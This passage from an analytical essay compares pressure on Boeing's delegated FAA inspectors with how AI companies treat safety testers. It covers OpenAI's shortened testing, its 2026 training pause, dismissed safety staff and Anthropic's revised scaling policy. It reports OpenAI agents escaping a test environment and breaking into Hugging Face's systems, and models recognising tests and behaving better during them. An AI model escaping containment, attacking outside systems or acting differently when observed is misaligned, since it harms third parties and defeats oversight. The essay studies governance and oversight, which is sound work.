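The steep fall between 2019 and 2022 is hard to interpret because the survey also changed. Boeing ran the earlier surveys itself, but an outside company ran the 2022 survey and the FAA helped write the questions. In the FAA's own survey in mid-2021, less than a year before the 2022 survey, 35% still raised concerns about their independence. Part of the fall may therefore come from the change in method, although the FAA asked a somewhat different question, apparently of a small sample.

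The surveys from 2022 onwards are easier to compare. About 700 people answered in 2022 and 600 in 2024, so chance alone would rarely produce a fall in reported interference from 13.9% to 8.9% (p ≈ .004). However, a drop in the response rate could have exaggerated the fall. If 71% had answered in 2024, as in 2022, there would have been about 36 more responses. If all 36 had reported interference, the 2024 rate would have been about 14%, and the improvement would disappear. That is unlikely, but employees who fear retaliation have a reason to ignore a survey their employer commissioned.

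Boeing surveyed its unit members again in 2025. The response rate fell to 62%, and Boeing reported a "statistically significant improvement" since 2022 without giving a percentage. A figure for fear of retaliation would also be useful, because in 2022 this fear was more common than interference, and people who are afraid may give in before anyone pressures them.

Employees also filed more than three times as many Speak Up reports in 2024 as in 2023, and nearly four times as many by 2025. Boeing had made the channel more confidential, let employees track their reports and stopped assigning reports to the employee's direct manager, so people may well have come to trust it more. But the increase also came after a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight on 5 January 2024. Employees may have reported more because they were more worried or because Boeing urged them to.

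The FAA's investigation after the blowout found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The unit member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards (Michigan Public, 2025). The FAA also found hundreds of quality system failures at Boeing's factory and a supplier's. In September 2025 it proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024.

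This happened after Boeing restructured the unit and appointed the ombudsperson, so those reforms did not end the pressure. The unit member could recognise the problem without a code because the aircraft failed a fixed standard. A code might have given them something to quote, but the law already required them to act independently.

Boeing paid the FAA a $3.1 million fine in 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). The FAA had used its maximum legal authority, yet the fine was a small fraction of the price of one 737 MAX. In 2021, Boeing had agreed to pay $1.2 million over similar pressure on unit members at its South Carolina factory. Penalties of this size are unlikely to deter a company that is late on a delivery.

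The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, concluded in June 2025 that the blowout resulted from lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight and from ineffective inspections and audits by the FAA, so government inspectors can evidently miss problems too.

By July 2026 the FAA was satisfied enough to let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had taken over that job for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and had begun sharing it with Boeing in 2025. The decision followed an eight-month review of production and quality, according to Walsh's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026). It is a sign of progress, but the FAA was judging a company whose work it had failed to inspect properly. In November the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit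 of how the FAA oversees manufacturers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

### Whether the code deserves any credit

None of these improvements can be credited to the legally required code. Most of the measured drop in interference came before the FAA finished the rule, and Boeing has until May 2027 to comply. Companies sometimes act early when they know a rule is coming, but Boeing dropped the phrase "top priority" in 2023, and its unit members still reported less interference in 2024.

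The restructuring is a more plausible cause. Boeing moved unit members who do a lot of certification work into groups under supervisors with regulatory experience, and 2024 was the first full year of this arrangement. This changed who controlled their careers. Working alongside people with the same duty may also have made it easier to refuse, as Michael Davis would expect. The FAA also assigned each unit member a contact at the agency, so they had someone outside Boeing to call.

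Closer outside scrutiny may also have contributed. After the blowout, the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX, which probably reduced the pressure to deliver, and managers knew that investigators were watching. The survey slightly supports this explanation. Among unit members who work for Boeing's suppliers, the share who perceived interference also fell, from 3.4% in 2023 to zero in 2024. Boeing's new reporting lines may not explain that drop, although the group could be so small that one or two people made the difference.

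Future changes to pay could reduce or increase the pressure on unit members to approve aircraft. Boeing now assesses executives and employees partly on safety and quality, and a single company-wide score determines the annual bonuses of more than 100,000 people. If that score also rewards deliveries or profit, unit members who delay an aircraft will slightly reduce their own bonuses and their colleagues'.

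Even after May 2027, the code's effect will be hard to isolate at Boeing, because the company has to complete its entire safety management system by the same date. Airlines would be easier to study because the FAA has required them to have such systems since a 2015 rule. The new rule only requires them to add the code and make a few other changes, mostly to how they share and record information about hazards. Researchers could compare airlines that already described safety as their highest priority with airlines that had to add that statement. They could survey mechanics and inspectors in both groups before and after the change, asking whether anyone had pressed them to approve an aircraft they thought unfit to fly.

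## What happened to safety reviews and safety staff at AI companies

No American regulator certifies AI models before their release, so the people who test these models don't act for the government as Boeing's unit members do. They work under rules their employer wrote and can change. Most of the public evidence about how those rules work concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI may have had more trouble than its rivals, but more of its former staff have also been willing to talk.

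### The rules that companies write for their safety staff

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, staff test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An internal Safety Advisory Group studies the results and the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decision. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

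The committee therefore has something close to the authority to stop a release, but the testers do not. They can report a suspected breach of the framework under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation. Like NASA's system after Columbia, this gives objectors a way to be heard but does not let them block a decision.

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, made similar promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024. Staff could report breaches anonymously to a named official, and the company promised not to use contracts to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. It also disclosed that, under the policy's previous version, it had finished one set of tests three days late. The breach was trivial, but disclosing it set a useful precedent because outsiders can rarely find out whether a company has met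 its own testing schedule.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven companies in the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that OpenAI did so only after press reports about the contracts it gave departing staff. California's Senate Bill 53 has since required large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, but employees still depend on the wording of their company's policy for much else. These policies mostly cover how to report a problem, and give much less guidance on how long a test must last or how freely testers may talk to outside experts during ordinary work.

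### OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Piper published company papers, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, confirmed the clause about shares. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise unless it bound both sides.

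Daniel Kokotajlo, one employee who refused to sign, expected to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Few testers could afford to lose that much, and those who signed could not explain why they were silent.

In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that some safety staff at OpenAI had felt pressed to rush a new set of tests to meet the May launch date that the company's leaders had set for its GPT-4o model. The company had invited employees to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but accepted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team told the paper that the tests had taken about a week, and that this was enough time but not the best way to do them.

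Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned the same May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He described a general drift in priorities and did not identify a review that managers had overruled.

An earlier, more disputed dismissal closely resembles what happened in 2026. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He later said he had sent three outside researchers a document on safety and security for comment, after removing anything sensitive, and that sharing such documents was normal at the company. He also said he had received a warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that raising concerns had led to his dismissal. Nobody outside the company has been able to compare the document with the rule he supposedly broke.

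In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. Michael Davis thought a professional code makes this kind of joint effort by staff possible, but the signatories made no promises to each other, such as to refuse to approve a model after an incomplete review.

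### From months of testing to days

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them told the paper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers expected to have less than a week to examine a model called o3.

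OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

OpenAI did not deny the shorter testing period, so the dispute is about what the review lost. Automation can save time on tests that someone has already designed. If ninety tests used to take six weeks and a computer can now run them in two days, the review is no weaker. But GPT-4's tester described a danger that people found by exploring. A team with five days would have to explore about twelve times as fast to find what GPT-4's testers found after two months.

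METR had about three weeks with o3 and a related model, and wrote that it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time using only simple software tools. This is better evidence than an anonymous complaint because METR made the statement publicly under its own name and described how the time limit affected its work. But three weeks is much longer than the few days in the newspaper's account. Testers evidently had very different amounts of time, so a single figure for "the testing period" can overstate or understate how long a particular tester had.

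OpenAI did delay a release in July 2025. It had planned to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify the model on their own computers. Altman said the company needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas, and noted that nobody can take weights back once they are public. OpenAI released the model in August. Altman had given a different reason for an earlier postponement, so safety may not have been the only cause of the July delay.

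### The training pause of August 2026

OpenAI took a much more expensive step after its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from working on any research task where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then checked each task before allowing it to resume.

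In a longer pause that followed, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model improves by being rewarded for good results. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many tasks involving Astra, a model it had not yet released, were also waiting for more secure computer systems.

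OpenAI has documented the pause, but it is less clear that its written framework caused it. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) also wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to a pause, and that it was the company's first in response to safety concerns. In its own post, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, Astra's possible Critical status and the Hugging Face incident, but did not say that the framework obliged it to stop.

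The April 2025 framework told OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let some Astra training and testing continue under stricter security. This could satisfy the rule, because the company was specifying safeguards and allowed work only where they were in place. A stricter reader could object that "halt" should mean stopping all development. OpenAI also had more discretion while it was uncertain whether Astra met the threshold, which it confirmed only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

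OpenAI's pause is more impressive because the company had good commercial reasons not to pause. In *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) reported that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had grown by 18% to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Investors were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster.

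However, Altman said that OpenAI still expected to launch a new model soon, and that the pause would affect later releases. A distant release is easier to delay than an imminent one. Liu also reported that some internet users suspected companies might start blaming safety for training runs that had simply gone badly. No evidence supports this in OpenAI's case, but outsiders would find it hard to disprove.

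OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) point out that OpenAI's documentation describes Astra as harder to monitor than earlier models. The review had therefore gained time and better security but had not kept the model off the market. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported another pause in September.

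### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. During that time, only selected security partners would have access under its tiered scheme, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on one test of finding known security flaws, slightly ahead of the leading American models that Z.ai compared it with.

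Z.ai did delay releasing the weights. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a technical article that quotes the company's announcement, reports that they were not on the usual websites on 18 August. They can now be downloaded from Z.ai's own page for the model, also titled *GLM-5.3*. The company writes there that the model's hacking ability had grown "faster than we expected", but it does not mention the delay or give the results of the extra tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners.

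*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) cites a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who said that to their knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights before. Z.ai's delay was therefore a real change in practice, but a modest one, because the company fixed its length before the tests began and apparently did not publish any result that would have extended it. A review with a guaranteed end date can find faults and get them fixed, but people who expect the release on day fourteen will have the same trouble stopping it as the tester with a Friday launch.

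Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication, so any safeguard that depended on its own servers would protect the public only until then. But the two weeks may still have been valuable, because its partners could use them to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers got the same tool.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He was responsible for the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). ifeng's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) adds that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He argued that the debate should go beyond particular rules and laws to the culture inside AI companies.

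Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces the main passages of Robinson's essay as quoted by TechCrunch. Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

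Robinson considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture. But he and his colleagues had been hurrying from one launch to the next and seldom had time to think about large changes, let alone make them. Diane Vaughan would probably recognise this account. The pace of work was enough to keep Robinson from questioning the standard, without anyone having to order him to skip a test or suppress a report. He concluded that much of the incentive for safety has to come from outside the company, which is closer to the sceptics' view of codes.

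OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also pointed to better security, more work with outside evaluators and earlier detection of bad behaviour. The August pause supports his first claim. Robinson does not appear to have named a review that managers cut short or overruled, so his essay and OpenAI's reply can both be accurate.

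Some readers doubted Robinson's motives. ifeng quotes online comments saying that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own, because it is easier to follow one's conscience after getting rich. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. Wealth might explain why he could afford to leave, but it is not a reason to disbelieve him. If he still holds shares in OpenAI, criticising the company works against his own interests.

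### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. The table lists the reasons the employees say they were given, taken from the letter (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) and from posts quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

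| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Ways to monitor a model's reasoning; technical contact for METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Jasmine Wang | Joint head of the programme for safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT staff to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes |
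| Mikita Balesni | Tests of whether models behave as intended; an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and worked with board members and executives |

Korbak and Balesni had worked on investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to examine its internal records. In their report, the two organisations revealed how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. The three employees feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or to limit what outside auditors could see.

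The letter's main complaint is about unwritten norms. The three wrote that OpenAI had encouraged staff to disagree openly and consult independent experts, and that this was still normal a month earlier. They argued that if the same conduct could now end in dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They said they were worried that the norms were shifting, and that the company had been writing its policies for the investigation as it went along. They did not allege that OpenAI had formally changed a rule without telling anyone.

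OpenAI rejected this account. It told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with reporters, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. But it did not disclose what information the three had mishandled. According to ifeng, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, accepted that safety researchers have no unlimited right to reveal technical secrets, but argued that people could not judge the dismissals without knowing what kind of information was involved.

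The dismissals and OpenAI's general explanation are documented, but the private conversations are known only from the employees' side, and the reason for the dismissals is disputed. Both accounts could be true. If OpenAI's written policy required approval for every document sent to an outsider, but researchers had routinely skipped this step for years with their managers' knowledge, the three would have broken the policy while following normal practice. This would be normalisation of deviance applied to secrecy, and everyone else would feel that OpenAI had introduced a new rule when it suddenly enforced the old one.

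Such a gap also makes it easier for a company to remove a particular person. If most researchers have technically broken the rule, managers can choose whom to dismiss, and each dismissal looks justified. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information, but nothing public shows this. Koch emphasises that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with an outside auditor. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of a motive, because an internal inquiry could have ended that week for unrelated reasons.

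A professional code would not have settled the matter. ACM's code requires members to respect confidentiality, except for evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself. The three describe ordinary cooperation with evaluators whom the company had invited in, and none claims to have been exposing a violation. Whistleblower laws have the same limitation, because they mostly protect people who report a danger or a breach. A company rule could do more by listing in advance what staff may share with a named evaluator and who must approve the rest, and the three asked OpenAI to write one.

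Wang wrote that the message to her former colleagues was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If they believe this, the dismissals could weaken later reviews, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Evaluators depend on employees to explain what a record means or mention that a file is missing. Employees who have watched a colleague walk out with a security guard may answer only the questions they are asked. This effect is plausible, but so far the only evidence for it is what the three say they have heard from people still at the company.

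### Disagreement between researchers and managers

In late November Axios published an article based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, researchers and executives disagreed about how fast to develop AI and whether people could keep control of it. Some researchers thought the companies should pause training new models, while others were confident that people could stay in control. The greatest concern was about models that the companies were using internally but had not released.

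One of their reasons is that recent models can often recognise a test and may behave better during it. A tester could therefore get good results on all ninety tests and still learn little about how the model behaves elsewhere. Giving the tester more time or authority would not solve this unless someone could also design better tests.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said after the company's stock market debut that rapid development and safety did not necessarily conflict. He promised that Anthropic would not speed up the training and release of models until it was confident they were safe and under human control. His statements are compatible with what the researchers said, because both sides may want a safe release but disagree about how much evidence is enough.

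The interviews show that there was serious disagreement at both companies, but not how many employees shared the concerns. People unhappy with a decision are usually more willing to talk to a reporter. The account mentions no review that managers shortened or overruled.

### Why the public record is so one-sided

Almost every case here became public because an employee left, somebody spoke to a reporter or a company decided to make an announcement. People outside the company usually don't hear about objections that succeed. If a tester asks for two more weeks and the manager agrees before anyone has announced a launch date, customers never learn about the delay.

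Public resignations can be a misleading sign of how a company treats safety objections. Suppose safety staff at two companies each raise 100 serious objections in a year. Managers at the first company overrule five, and two of the people they overruled resign publicly. Managers at the second overrule 60, but most of those people fear for their shares or their careers, so only two resign publicly. Outsiders see two resignations at each company and cannot tell which one listens to its staff.

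The record is therefore biased in both directions, because it omits quiet successes as well as failures that people are afraid or contractually unable to discuss. The exit agreements that OpenAI dropped in 2024 had hidden such failures for years, and the agreements themselves were hidden. A company that announces more delays may also just be better at publicity. When OpenAI paused training, Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right or may have been applying a lower standard, and its decision not to pause is consistent with either.

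Companies could reduce this uncertainty fairly cheaply. Boeing's surveys of its unit members produced evidence without anyone having to resign. An AI company could hire an outside firm to ask its safety staff whether anyone had pressed them to shorten, narrow or approve a test, and could publish the results every year. No AI company appears to publish such a survey. Companies could also publish the dates on which testers received each model and how many objections managers accepted or rejected. Even a single detail about timing can be useful, as with METR's account of its three weeks with o3.

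### What made the difference

OpenAI had a written framework both when it hurried the tests of GPT-4o in 2024 and when it paused training of Astra in 2026, so having one cannot explain the difference, but the test results could. GPT-4o tested below the level that would have barred its release, so nothing in the framework prevented the May launch. Astra's results suggested that it might be at the Critical level, which required the company to act.

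A threshold of this kind makes it hard for managers to ignore a bad result, but it does not guarantee testers enough time to find one. It also gives a company under pressure a reason to prefer short tests, because an undetected danger cannot trigger the threshold. It would not help the tester with thirty clean results. The EU's Code of Practice recommends a minimum testing time, which comes closer to solving this problem.

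The Hugging Face incident probably mattered as much as the threshold. By August, OpenAI had direct evidence that its models could break out of a test environment and attack a real company. NASA likewise grounded its shuttles over obvious dangers but not over foam. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its announcement lists the incident first among the developments that prompted them. If a company pauses only after an accident, its review may protect the next model, but it failed to prevent the accident.

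Two of the delays concerned model weights, which a company cannot recall once it has published them. When OpenAI releases a model only through its own servers, it can add safeguards later or withdraw the model, so a manager can argue for launching now and fixing problems afterwards, a habit Robinson criticised. That argument fails for published weights, which may be why OpenAI in 2025 and Z.ai in 2026 were willing to wait.

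Executives also announced all of these delays themselves. No tester at an AI company is publicly known to have stopped a launch that senior managers wanted, although this could easily have happened in private. The closest thing to such a power is a rule OpenAI introduced with the August pause. OpenAI's monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary. The teams then have thirty minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

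This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. A similar rule would have helped Robert Lund's engineers, who also had only half an hour. OpenAI's rule covers training runs and tests, which can resume the next morning at some cost, but it does not cover launches. If it did, the tester in the opening example would not have to show on Friday that the model was dangerous. The sixty missing tests would be enough to postpone the release.

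## Whether a code can hold when rival companies keep releasing

Suppose the tester refuses to sign on Friday, the other reviewers refuse too, and the company postpones the launch. The rival's product is still on sale, and by Monday the manager may be asking how long the company can wait. A shared code makes it harder for the manager to find a reviewer who will sign, but it does not stop another company from releasing first unless that company's reviewers also follow the code and can delay a launch.

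The problem gets worse as more companies enter the market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company's review stops a dangerous kind of model 90% of the time, independently of the others. If five companies can build such a model, the chance that all five hold it back is 59%. With twelve companies, the number whose safety frameworks METR compared, the chance falls to 28%.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a puzzle from game theory to describe the companies' position. Suppose two companies each gain 8 if both finish their tests before releasing. If only one releases early, it gains 10 and the other gains 2. If both release early, each gains 4, because accidents damage customers' trust in both. Each company gains more by releasing early whatever the other does, but if both do so, they each gain 4 instead of 8. Even this example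 may be too hopeful, because it assumes that both companies would like a joint delay. A company that is far behind may prefer to catch up while the leader waits.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision about rivals to its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have raised the danger to the public, so its own precautions could do less to reduce it. The framework discusses this under "marginal risk", meaning the extra danger that one model adds when others already exist.

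OpenAI set several conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a rival's release. It must rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The critics interviewed in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) were not reassured. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies might downgrade risks just as their models came close to posing them. Others praised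 the framework for its clearer risk categories. OpenAI also had no legal duty to publish the clause. A company without such a clause could still react to rivals, and outsiders might never find out.

The condition about staying more protective than the rival is weaker than it sounds because it sets no fixed minimum. Suppose we could score safeguards out of 100, and OpenAI requires 80 when a rival releases a dangerous model with 40. OpenAI could go down to 41. If the rival then cut its safeguards to 20, OpenAI could follow to 21. While OpenAI would still be more careful than the rival, the rival's cuts would determine how far OpenAI could lower its own safeguards. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI would compare each step with a world that the rival had already made more dangerous, much as NASA compared each damaged O-ring with earlier damage.

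The argument also works better for misuse than for harm that models cause on their own. If criminals can already use a rival's model to write malicious software, a second such model probably helps them less than the first did. But the harm that OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face did not depend on what other companies had released. OpenAI distinguishes between these two dangers elsewhere in the framework, but not in the clause on rivals. The clause would be safer if it applied only to misuse.

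OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment under the clause publicly and does not appear to have announced one, so it has probably never used the clause. But a rival's release can also affect an ordinary review. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it must consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". The group could therefore accept a weaker safeguard partly because of a rival's release, without OpenAI invoking the clause.

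### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. In version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), Anthropic kept its existing protections but no longer promised that it would meet stricter future standards whatever its rivals did.

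Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told *Time*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

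Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with competition. Its capability thresholds were ambiguous in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results did not prove that the risk was high, and longer laboratory trials ended only after more powerful models were available. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, had written that the security needed against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

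Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe another problem with the old policy. If crossing a threshold could force a company to pause, the company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed it. A promise meant to protect the review could therefore have distorted its findings. This is a serious argument against attaching a large automatic penalty to a judgement the company makes about itself, though it is weaker if somebody else makes the judgement.

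Anthropic replaced the pledge with public safety goals, which it can miss without breaking a commitment, and with reports on its models' risks every three to six months. It also made some promises that depend on what rivals do. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match one of its most capable models, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes these commitments in an appendix.

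The first promise applies when Anthropic is comfortably ahead, which is when release pressure from rivals should be weakest. The second could do more, but only if several companies adopted it. Each would then have to match the others' safeguards, which could sustain a high standard or, just as easily, a low one. A low standard could persist because each company needs strong evidence of the others' caution before its own promise takes effect, so one company would have to be cautious before its promise required it.

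Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, at first disliked Anthropic's new policy but later came to view it more favourably. They thought the company had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it would not keep. They also liked the risk reports. But a company attracts far more attention by openly breaking a promise to pause than by publishing a report that admits high risk and releasing the model anyway. They feared that other companies would weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They pointed out that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

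The old pledge was also less firm than many people believed. The first version, in 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund note that this exception was in a footnote, and that Anthropic did not correct people who thought the commitment was binding. The exception had thus widened from emergencies to ordinary competition, and in 2026 it became the main policy.

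This looks like the erosion that Vaughan described, but it could also be learning. The test that Barkett and colleagues proposed is inconclusive here, because Anthropic cited both what it had learned about measuring risk and what it expected rivals to do.

In November 2026 a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives accused Anthropic in *The MisAnthropic Statement* of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length, so "quietly" does not fit it, but the word better fits a change from May 2025. Anthropic was then about to bring in a stricter security standard for its models, and it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Few people read the footnotes of a security policy, though the change is listed on the policy's public page, where Anthropic (2026) calls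 it a minor revision.

Anthropic still paused after dropping the pledge, having added a sentence in April 2026 to clarify that it remained free to do so. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI had paused part of its training in August. A company can evidently hold back alone despite competition, at least for a while. But executives made both decisions, and a tester at Anthropic could not have used the current policy to demand the November pause.

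A tester who hopes to rely on California's Senate Bill 53 should also check which document contains the promise, because the state may not be able to enforce a commitment that appears only in a company's voluntary policy. Anthropic deals with its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that applies the "relevant parts" of its approach.

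### Proposals to bind people at every company

A professional code applies to members whoever employs them, so in principle it could also cover testers at rival companies. But nobody has to join a professional society to work on AI. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes to change that by requiring a licence to build commercial AI products.

Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI systems that companies and researchers built during the Covid-19 pandemic to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. Some took four weeks or less to build. One review examined 62 systems that used chest scans and found none fit for clinical use, yet hospitals were already using some tools on patients. Many of the faults were basic errors in training or testing. Sharma argues that licensed engineers would hesitate to sell such a product because they could lose their livelihood.

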